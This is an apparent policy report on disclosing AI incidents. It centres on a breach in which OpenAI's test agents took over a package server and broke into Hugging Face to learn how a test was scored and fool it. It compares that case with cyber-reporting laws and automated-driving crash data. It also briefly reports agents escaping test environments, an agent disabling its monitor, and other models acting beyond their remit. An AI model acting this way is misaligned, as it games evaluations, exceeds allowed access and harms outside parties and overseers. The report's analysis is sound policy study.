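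Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer must settle contested facts before it has to report, although reporting is meant to bring out those facts. The dates support this objection. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before outsiders could read about the falsified records. Even on 10 August, OpenAI's witness told legislators that he could not yet definitively classify the breach under the law.

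A report would have given the state little new information anyway, because OpenAI's blog post of 21 July already contained more than SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring light reports on a much wider range of events, including those involving unreleased models, and giving agencies the power to write detailed rules and to investigate. Governments would also warn companies that have the same vulnerability and exchange some findings with allies. In return, developers would get clear rules on confidentiality and could report less urgent events periodically.

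### The notice to the EU

GovAI and Fischer and Presta both report that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Neither says what the notice contained or when OpenAI sent it, and the text does not appear to be public. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation was probably preliminary, because in early December the Commission was reportedly still planning to open formal ones.

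OpenAI may not have had to send the notice. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and that the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, isn't binding. The Act may also exclude testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion is more likely to cover the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage, than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which was publicly available by late July.

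The Act's secrecy rules would probably protect the notice even if OpenAI sent it voluntarily. But those rules bind officials, so they shouldn't prevent OpenAI from publishing its own notice. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator received more information than the public did.

### What OpenAI published and withheld

| Subject | Published | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
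| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol's name; the research model's approximate size and purpose | The research model's internal name | None |
| Logs | Statistics, excerpts and paraphrases | Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that investigators received | Intellectual property, for limits on quoting the models' reasoning |
| Flaws used | A general account on 21 July, Artifactory's name on 28 July, a technical description on 26 August | Exploit code | None directly, but OpenAI said in July that it was working with the vendor on a repair |
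| Safeguards that failed | Weak network controls and missed warnings | Why staff let the test continue in June | None |
| Instructions to the agents | The purpose of the test | The exact prompt | None; OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it |
| Other services affected | Modal, a cloud company | The name of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | None |

Patching the flaws removed most of the reason to keep them secret. OpenAI at first described Artifactory only as third-party software, then published a technical description after working with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. Hugging Face went further and included lines of code in its post-mortem. Some risk remains because a patch protects only the customers who install it, but that is a reason to omit working exploit code, not the whole description.

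The intellectual property argument does not depend on whether repairs have been made. OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts but limited their public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. A rival might well learn something about OpenAI's training methods from a thousand long transcripts, but it is much harder to see what it would learn from a thirty-first excerpt, especially if it could read a paraphrase.

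Raw logs of an attack can also contain working credentials. Hugging Face analysed its logs with a model on its own computers, partly to keep the stolen credentials in-house. Once a company replaces the credentials, this reason for withholding the logs mostly disappears too.

The other omissions are harder to justify. Organization 1 may have wanted privacy, and the public would learn very little from the research model's internal name. The prompt matters more because it would show how hard OpenAI had pushed the agents to succeed. Explaining the June decision might embarrass the company or help someone sue it, but neither risk makes the explanation a trade secret. OpenAI writes that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, which may partly explain the omissions.

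OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood analysis. The investigators stated that, apart from the cuts they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is better than a company's assurance about its own redactions, because it comes from outsiders who had seen the original. But OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the signs in May, and the investigators did not assess the company's response. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

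### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

Voluntary disclosure arguably worked in this breach because Hugging Face went public first. By 20 July OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, since Hugging Face had a server address that led to OpenAI and had already gone to law enforcement. OpenAI was slower when no victim had gone public. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

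But Hugging Face's announcement probably explains why OpenAI admitted its role so quickly, more than why it did so at all. OpenAI's own monitoring produced the alert that led it to the stolen credentials, so it would probably have contacted Hugging Face anyway. KQED reports that, a day before admitting the breach, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the website GitHub. Anthropic also published its three incidents, although the victims it reached had noticed nothing.

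A more accurate reading is that the public learned only what the two companies chose to reveal. OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention that the alert came six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, or that staff had seen related behaviour in May and June. Both facts became public in August. OpenAI also wrote at first that the agents had broken in to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Outsiders could correct OpenAI's account only because the company had given them access.

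Even so, the companies told the public a good deal. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what people still needed to know, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. Within five weeks, OpenAI had explained how the test environment worked, how its safeguards differed from those on public products, how long detection took and which warnings it had missed. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without answering any of those questions.

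### What secrecy hid and what nobody had to report

Confidentiality rules probably account for only a small part of the information that is still missing. They cover OpenAI's notice to the EU and its correspondence with the AI Office. They may also cover what federal agencies received, and any mention of the research model in the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must send OES. Any other material OpenAI gave OES in their talks may be easier for the public to obtain than a formal report would have been, because SB 53 exempts only certain documents from disclosure.

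No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about most of the missing information, including the internet access in May, the takeover of Artifactory in June and the decision to keep testing. Under the EU's voluntary code, a full analysis of the breach's causes might have included these events, but only after the breach had happened and only if it counted as a serious incident.

Governments would therefore learn more from a wider duty to report than the public would learn from access to the government files. If OpenAI had been obliged to report near misses, the agents' unauthorised internet access on 26 May might have qualified, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the attack. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' message board, which an internal team had noticed in May.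 A duty to report would have given that team a reason to tell those leaders about the board.

Mission Local reports that members of Congress have since asked OpenAI for key documents "to little avail", and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. Bonta can demand documents that OES could not, but he might keep them confidential while he investigates.

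## Cyberattack reports: legal protection and delayed disclosure

Companies have long hesitated to report cyberattacks to the government, for much the same reasons that AI developers hesitate to report their failures. Three US statutes, from 2002, 2015 and 2022, address this by keeping companies' reports confidential and limiting what officials may do with them. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule instead requires listed companies to disclose serious attacks publicly within days, and lets the government delay disclosure only for a fixed time.

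### Three laws that protect a company's report

All three statutes exempt qualifying information from the Freedom of Information Act and from state records laws. They also provide that a company does not give up trade-secret protection by sharing the information. They differ in what they require of the company and in how far they restrict regulators and courts.

| | Critical Infrastructure Information Act (2002) | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA (2022) |
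|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Information about the security of critical infrastructure | Technical details of cyber threats and defences | Reports of serious cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| Company's duty | None; to gain protection it must submit voluntarily and mark the information | None; to gain protection it must follow the act's procedures | Report an incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 |
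| Use by regulators and courts | No direct use in civil cases without the company's consent | No use to penalise lawful activity; no lawsuits over the sharing itself | No enforcement based solely on the report, with one exception; the report is not evidence in court |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with no expiry date | Expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it | Duties not yet in force |

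Unlike SB 53's exemption, the 2002 act's protection continues when another government receives a copy. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a state that receives protected information from a federal agency may not release it under its own records law, and it needs the company's written consent to pass the information to anyone else.

The same act expressly allows the government to warn particular companies, a whole industry or the general public, as long as it hides the source and any proprietary details. SB 53 has no such clause. If it did, California's emergency office could tell every developer that agents were escaping through package-fetching programs without saying whose agent had done it.

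The 2002 act protects only the government's copy of the information, so it doesn't stop a plaintiff from obtaining the same facts elsewhere, for example by demanding the company's own logs in a lawsuit. Congress and its auditors can see the information, and prosecutors can use it. These limits seem sensible, since a company should not be able to hide evidence by submitting it to an agency. Like the Trade Secrets Act, the 2002 act punishes officials who leak information but has no penalty for withholding too much.

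Two conditions limit its value to AI developers. It covers only information submitted to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST and the NSA, the other two agencies behind the October guidance, are outside the department. The submission must also be "voluntary", which the U.S. Code defines as made without an agency using legal authority to compel it. Developers can probably still meet that test, because the White House's October demand cites no such authority. If Congress made AI incident reports mandatory, it would need to write new protections for them.

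### The 2015 act and its lapses

The 2015 act protects defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a known attack, and "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of a security flaw, a way of exploiting it, or the harm an incident caused. Agencies must refuse records requests for this material, and the Department of Homeland Security must pass it on to other federal agencies automatically. SB 53 lets an official decide whether to pass reports on.

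Companies may also share indicators with one another without breaking antitrust law. This exemption matters to frontier developers because they are few and compete fiercely, which could make an exchange of information look like collusion. The exemption would let OpenAI tell a rival about a flaw its agents had exploited, but under the U.S. Code it would not permit the two companies to exchange prices or plans for future products.

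The act has an expiry date, and since autumn 2025 Congress has extended it only for short periods. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful". A stopgap funding bill in September moved the expiry date to 11 December, and a bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the act again.

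A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stalled over an issue that has little to do with information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) that business groups have asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take over the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to lead the committee.

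The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He gave no figures, but his impression is plausible. A company considering its first report has more reason to wait out a gap of a few weeks than one with established partners and lawyers who know the rules.

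### How much companies shared

Inspectors general must report to Congress every two years on how agencies have carried out the 2015 act. Their reports must cover the number of indicators received and whether officials passed them on promptly. The unclassified parts are public. SB 53 has no comparable check on what officials do with AI incident reports.

In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators through the department's automated system, while about 190 were receiving them. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This was partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns, so the fall doesn't measure companies' willingness alone. These figures also leave out what companies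 share through industry associations. Indicators vary enormously in value, and a clear account of one new technique may help defenders more than a million suspicious internet addresses.

Even so, protection from lawsuits and records requests was not enough to make most participants contribute, according to the 2018 figures. The act may have made this worse by forbidding agencies to withhold indicators from companies that share none. A company can receive everyone else's warnings without the work or risk of writing its own. The rule has a good purpose, to stop the government from using access to warnings to extract information, but it removes an obvious incentive to contribute. An exchange among half a dozen frontier developers would have an advantage, because every member would soon notice who never contributed.

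### CIRCIA's compulsory reports

Congress turned to compulsory reporting in 2022, after the attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the operator of the Colonial Pipeline. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rules would cover about 316,000 organisations. A report must describe the affected systems, the flaws the attacker exploited and the defences in place, so it would contain much of what a rival or another attacker might want. If a company does not report, CISA can ask it for information and issue a subpoena if it does not answer adequately within 72 hours.

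In return, the act addresses the fear that plaintiffs will use a candid report against the company that filed it. Nobody can use the report in a trial or a regulatory hearing, or obtain it through the pre-trial exchange of evidence. The same goes for drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare it. Logs and emails that the company would have created anyway remain available. Regulators may not bring an enforcement case based on information they learned solely from the report, unless they have agreed to accept reports to CISA as satisfying their own rules. These limits do not expire, unlike the 12 months of relief that the White House reportedly discussed for AI developers.

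CIRCIA also requires more of officials than SB 53 or the EU's AI Act does. CISA must review each report immediately, look for a connection to a continuing threat, and quickly issue warnings that do not identify the victim. It must make the report available to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. Every month, it must brief congressional leaders on the number of reports received, the trends they show and how officials have used them, according to the U.S. Code. It must also set principles for when and how to share information about security flaws, while California's "strongly consider" clause includes no comparable principles.

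The reporting duties have not begun, because they start only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule. The agency missed its statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule reached the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026) and was still waiting for review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). CISA has meanwhile expanded its existing reporting form to include codes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Codes like these would let an agency publish how often attackers used each technique without publishing any company's account.

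Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which incidents and organisations to cover. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" in AI proposals with CIRCIA's trouble in settling what companies must report, four years after Congress acted. The comparison is a useful warning to legislators who want to leave AI definitions to a later rule. SB 53 avoided this delay by putting its definition, though flawed, in the statute.

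### AI incidents that fall outside these laws

None of the three laws requires a human attacker. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an "incident" as an occurrence that jeopardises a computer system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. The invented agent's break-in at the freight company would qualify. However, CIRCIA requires only the organisation that "experiences" the incident to report it. The freight company might have to report the theft of its records, but the developer would have no duty to report it, even though only the developer knows why the agent did it.

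The Hugging Face breach would have raised the same problem, because OpenAI, not the victim, held the agents' transcripts. OpenAI arguably experienced an incident of its own when its agents took administrator control of its package server, Artifactory. The final rule would determine whether that was serious enough to report. CIRCIA excludes attacks carried out in good faith at the request of the system's owner, which protects hired security testers. A developer could rely on that exclusion when its agents attack a practice target it built for them, but Hugging Face had not requested an attack.

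The 2015 act would protect the technical part of a developer's account, such as the flaw and how the agent used it. Protection for the rest is less certain, because the act covers only information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat. A description of how training taught the agent to get around access controls explains the incident, but a court might decide that defenders could identify the threat without it.

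Other AI failures involve no threat to a computer. Anthropic's model submitted visa applications and a police tip through channels open to anyone, so these laws probably don't cover reports about either. They are even less likely to cover reports about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The laws also exclude conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which may leave out some jailbreaks. An agent that switches off its own monitor inside a sealed test is a harder case. The Code defines a security vulnerability to include any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, and a tendency to disable monitors might fit that definition, though no court appears to have considered the argument.

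Daniel told Roll Call that the 2015 act's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. Updating the definitions to include such attacks would help developers report what others do to them, but would do little for reports about what their own models have done.

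The difference matters because Congress wrote these protections mainly for victims. A government can reasonably promise a hospital that no regulator will use its report of a ransomware attack against it, but that promise looks much less reasonable if the company reporting the attack built the agent that carried it out. CIRCIA's rule on evidence would suit AI incident reports better than its limit on regulators. The evidence rule would let a developer write a frank account of the causes, while the hospital could still sue and obtain the original logs.

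### Publication within four business days

The SEC's rule, by contrast, normally requires a listed company to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The notice must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

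The company can leave out technical detail about its response, its systems or their weaknesses if publishing it would impede the response or the repair. It can postpone the whole notice only if the US Attorney General finds that publication poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC in writing. The delays have fixed lengths:

- up to 30 days at first;
- up to 30 more if the risk continues;
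- in extraordinary circumstances, a final period of up to 60 days, for national security only.

After those 120 days, the company would need a special order from the SEC. Justice Department guidelines from December 2023 tell officials to ask whether the disclosure would be dangerous, which is a separate question from whether the incident itself was dangerous. An attack on a power company may be dangerous even if a short notice about it wouldn't help anyone repeat it. Officials applying SB 53's sharing clause would benefit from making the same distinction.

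The best-known delay involved AT&T. In April 2024 the company learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the theft. By then the police had caught at least one suspect, so the delay may have served a purpose, but about 110 million customers went without a warning for most of those 84 days. Neither the department nor the SEC appears to publish a count of the delays granted, so outsiders can't tell whether officials use the exception sparingly.

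Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack. Banking associations cited such tactics when they asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the requirement. The rule had not yet taken effect when the gang complained, but the objection has some force, because a disclosure deadline gives attackers something to threaten victims with. The objection is weaker for control incidents, since an AI agent is unlikely to extort its developer that way, although a thief who had stolen a model's weights might try it.

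Under a rule like this, the public would have received a short account of the invented freight incident in March. The developer could have left out the flaw until users had installed the repair in June, without needing the Attorney General's permission. Letting companies omit details probably prevents more harm than letting them delay reports, and the public loses much less information. The weakness is that the company decides what to omit. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which would let developers redact their own reports with no one to rule on disputes.

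The actual SEC rule would reach few AI incidents. It applies only to listed companies, and only to incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. When Google's Gemini hacked three other companies, the damage was mainly to those companies' systems. The incident must also be material, which means important to investors. A model's escape that ought to alarm every other developer could be financially trivial to a company worth trillions of dollars.

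### Labels for passing information on

The Traffic Light Protocol, which the October guidance uses and the international association FIRST maintains, allows several levels of sharing between full secrecy and publication. The sender chooses one of five labels, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. The last column shows how a developer might label parts of the freight report in March, before the repair.

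| Label | Who may see the information | Part of the freight report |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Working passwords the agent found |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Training details, for the regulator's technical staff |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | The flaw, for the program's maker and its customers |
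| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not public channels | The type of safeguard that failed, for other developers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The harm |

The labels are quick to apply and need no legislation, and engineers at frontier developers already know them. However, they don't expire. The flaw in the freight example would still be labelled amber in July, after nearly everyone had installed the repair, unless the developer remembered to issue a new version. A developer could solve this by adding a review date to each label.

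### When a weakness has no repair

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure adds a rule about timing, which the labels lack. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. OpenAI broadly followed this practice with the flaws in Artifactory.

Most finders also set a deadline, because a maker might never repair a flaw if it knew the finder would stay silent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, generally allows 45 days. After the deadline, either group can publish the flaw even if the maker hasn't repaired it. Publication exposes some users to attack, but it also lets users switch the product off or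 find another defence, and makers work faster when they face the threat of publication.

Delayed disclosure suits the parts of an AI incident that are ordinary software, but it is a poor fit for weaknesses in a model's behaviour. A developer can retrain a model so that it disables its monitor less often, but may have no way to show that it never will. The retraining can also fail on an instruction that nobody has tried. The same weakness can also affect several companies' products. Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Someone who finds a shared weakness has to warn several developers, and one company's improvement does not protect the customers of the others.

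The Hugging Face breach involved both kinds of weakness. JFrog could patch Artifactory, but no one could patch the agents' readiness to break into another company to find out how a test was scored. A rule that withheld details until a fix was ready would have released the details about Artifactory within weeks. It might have kept the agents' behaviour secret permanently, even though other developers could learn more from that behaviour than from the Artifactory flaw.

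It is therefore better to disclose a model's behaviour by a fixed date than to wait for a repair. A developer could have, say, 90 days to reduce the problem and warn others whose models might share it. It would then publish what the model did, how often, and which safeguards outside the model stopped it. The exact prompts could stay private for longer if they still worked. Some risk would remain, since attackers can use a general description to work out where to look. But other developers need that description to test their own models, and they can limit what an agent can reach even if they cannot fully correct what it tries to do.

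## Automated-driving crashes: public data with redacted fields

The US government already publishes individual incident reports about one kind of AI, automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has released a file of crashes each month since June 2022, and every entry names the company that reported it. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three of the answers on its form. Tesla has done so for nearly every crash involving its driver-assistance software, while most of its large competitors let the public read what happened.

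### Who reports, and how fast

NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). Unlike the White House's October demand that AI developers report incidents, the order rests on a statute, which lets NHTSA require reports from any person. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together but requires a human to watch the road throughout. It also covers automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions.

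The latest version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash falls into one of these groups:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
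| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

Companies that report late or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency often began its own follow-up several days later, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. NHTSA now expects about 9,574 reports a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants to end reporting for driver assistance because half of new cars now offer some form of it. NHTSA considered the Alliance's comment and 13 others,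 and left the reporting order unchanged.

The deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash, so companies that don't look for crashes get more time to report them. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks late, from a social media post, because it had not set up its cars' data links to report crashes. California's 15-day rule has the same gap, which benefits AI developers with weak monitoring.

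### Three fields that companies can claim

NHTSA settled most arguments about confidentiality before any crash occurred. It told companies that it would publish nearly every field on the reporting form, including the vehicle's model, the city, the speed and the severity of any injury, because the public can usually get such facts from the police. It also cited the *Argus Leader* ruling and said it was giving no assurance of privacy, so a company would find it very hard to win a later claim that those fields are confidential.

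The order leaves three fields open to a claim of "confidential business information":

- the version of the driving system;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions the company designed the system for;
- the narrative, which is the company's written account of the crash.

To keep part of the narrative confidential, a company has to put brackets around the specific words and send NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. The order tells companies to keep these claims narrow. But if the company files the request properly, NHTSA withholds the words until its chief counsel rules, and the order sets no deadline for that. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to an earlier version of the file, warns that a redaction shows only that the company claimed the text was confidential. A company can therefore keep a paragraph private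 for a long time without anyone deciding that it contains a secret.

Some redactions clearly protect nothing. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30531-1821*, a copy of a 2021 entry from a Waymo contractor, the confidentiality notice appears in the middle of the names of two of the form's questions, about towing and air bags. This was probably a bracketing error, but it went into the public file.

### How much companies withhold

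The table combines two counts from 2026. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) covers driver assistance up to September. Noah Washington, a journalist at the motoring site Torque News, counted reports about automated driving before Tesla changed its policy in May.

| System | Company | Reports | Narratives withheld in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Tesla | Nearly 4,000 | 99.9% |
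| Driver assistance | GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota | Far fewer | Almost none |
| Automated driving | Waymo | 697 | None |
| Automated driving | Avride | 41 | None |
| Automated driving | Zoox | 32 | None |
| Automated driving | Tesla | 18 | All, until May 2026 |

Tesla accounts for about 85% of driver-assistance reports, so most narratives in that category are missing. Its share doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous. Lambert thinks they probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies whose cars send back more data may report more crashes.

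Tesla also withholds the software version and the operating conditions on virtually all of these reports. NHTSA noted in an early summary that several companies had claimed confidentiality for all three fields. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond real business secrets and removed facts essential for judging the systems.

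NHTSA receives the full text, so Washington seems wrong to argue that Tesla's redactions also prevent the agency from spotting patterns of failure. The redactions instead hurt outside researchers, insurers, other carmakers and anyone deciding whether to buy a Tesla.

### Two entries, with and without the narrative

The first entry below comes from Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-1731*. The second comes from Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, which reproduces the accounts Tesla released in May 2026 after withholding them for up to a year.

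| | Waymo, San Francisco, October 2021 | Tesla, Austin, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the narrative | A Jaguar I-Pace hit an SUV, or an SUV hit it, at 1 mph; no injuries | A Model Y hit a fixed object at 8 mph; one minor injury |
| What the narrative adds | The Waymo car braked behind stopped traffic, and the SUV ran into the back of it | The software would not move the car forward, so a remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence |
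| What remains unknown | The day and the streets, which NHTSA removes for privacy; how sharply the car braked | Why the software stopped; why the operator hit the fence |

A person was driving the Tesla, but for most of a year a researcher reading its entry would have suspected that the software had failed to notice a fence. Other robotaxi companies could learn from the crash about the design of remote control, but nobody could have learned this lesson from the other fields. Similarly, the form for a later Tesla entry records a crash with a fixed object in Dallas in September 2026, but the narrative in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car hitting a pothole at about 29 mph.

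The released accounts also changed the picture of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. In February, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) relayed an estimate that the robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers, based on 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles. According to Tesla's accounts of 17 crashes, another road user ran into its car in eight, the software hit something stationary in five, and remote operators did so in two. The other two involved a dog and a burst tyre. The estimate may still have been fair, since human drivers also get hit from behind and the comparison has to count those crashes too. But someone deciding whether the software is safe would care most about the five crashes in which it hit something stationary.

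When a fatal crash involves driver assistance, outsiders can often identify the people who died but can't find out why the crash happened. Lambert matches Tesla's redacted entries to local news reports using the city, vehicle, speed and time of the crash. One match, described in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026), was a New Jersey crash that killed a school board member. The public now knows that driver assistance was on, but can't read Tesla's account of what the system did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two other cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes, again with the reasons redacted. NHTSA removes the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect people's privacy, but some victims can still be identified. The information that could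 help prevent another death remains redacted.

### Waymo's permit file and Tesla's crash data

Waymo is the more open of the two companies about crashes, but in January 2022 it sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles in Sacramento to stop the department from releasing its full application for a permit to run driverless cars. An unnamed person had requested the application. The department let Waymo redact it before releasing it, but the requester objected to the redactions.

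The disputed passages described how Waymo's cars handled certain road conditions, when they handed control to a human, and how the company responded to collisions. Waymo argued that rivals could learn from its methods without paying to develop them, and that companies would invest less in California if the state released their secrets. The opposing argument was that people who share the road with driverless cars have a strong interest in knowing how those cars deal with emergencies. In February the judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages private.

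In Tesla's main dispute, the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for the crash-file fields that the agency had withheld at Tesla's request. In 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them private. It argued that competitors could count the crashes linked to each version of its hardware and software to work out how well each performed, and that this would cause it financial harm. The newspaper argued that the public needs to know which system was in use when a car crashed. As of September 2026, the version and narrative fields for Tesla's driver-assistance crashes were still almost all redacted.

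Tesla gave NHTSA a fuller version of its argument in March 2026, after the agency asked for data on eight reported incidents. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) maintains that release would reveal what its software can do, which data its cars record and how its staff investigate crashes. This argument is more convincing than a claim over a narrative, because the agency had asked for technical evidence. But Tesla wanted all of the marked material withheld, and did not explain in the letter which parts would help a rival, or how. In November, Rivers reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026) that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 questions about its new robotaxi contained no information.

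### Whether rivals' openness defeats the claim

Waymo and Zoox publish accounts of their crashes and remain in business, so it is hard to see why Tesla would have to withhold its own to survive as a competitor. The accounts describe what a car hit and how fast it was going, which is not enough information to build a driving system. They resemble the airbag features that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to treat as trade secrets. Waymo's permit file was closer to a design document, so Waymo can consistently publish its crash accounts while seeking to keep that file confidential.

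Tesla can reply that, unlike Waymo, which runs its own fleet, it sells software to millions of drivers and updates it often. A rival could use the thousands of crashes on file to compare successive versions and see which changes worked. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the software version, including any mention of it in a narrative, but not for removing the sentence about the fence.

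The companies also face different legal risks. In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, and a frank crash narrative could help future plaintiffs. Waymo risks less by publishing, because in most of its accounts someone else hits the Waymo car. Companies may therefore choose openness when it makes them look good, so Waymo's example is weaker evidence than it appears.

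Tesla's own conduct is better evidence of why it withholds crash accounts. Since May 2026 it has published accounts of its robotaxi crashes but withheld almost all accounts of crashes involving driver assistance. Robotaxis are the newer and more competitive business, so a company worried mainly about rivals would probably have done the reverse. Fear of lawsuits from customers and bereaved families is a likelier explanation, although Tesla might answer that rivals could learn much less from 17 robotaxi accounts than from 4,000 driver-assistance accounts.

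This may not matter under federal records law, because the *Argus Leader* test depends on how a company treats its own information, not on what its rivals publish. Unless the court also requires foreseeable commercial harm, Tesla could win a case over its narratives even if nobody could show that publishing them would reduce its sales.

Consumer Reports suggests a better rule, under which details of a crash on a public road would rarely, if ever, count as confidential. NHTSA could achieve most of this by no longer letting companies claim the narrative as confidential and by adding a separate field for technical details. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep the current arrangement for now.

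### What the public file has made possible

NHTSA uses the full reports to decide what to investigate. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after finding four reports of crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, say the data helped the agency encourage several voluntary recalls. NHTSA could have done all this without publishing the data, but publication lets outsiders ask why the agency hasn't acted.

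Outside researchers have also used the file. In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida used federal and California records to compare about 2,100 crashes involving vehicles with automation to about 35,000 involving ordinary cars. The automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. Studies like this depend more on consistent fields than on long narratives.

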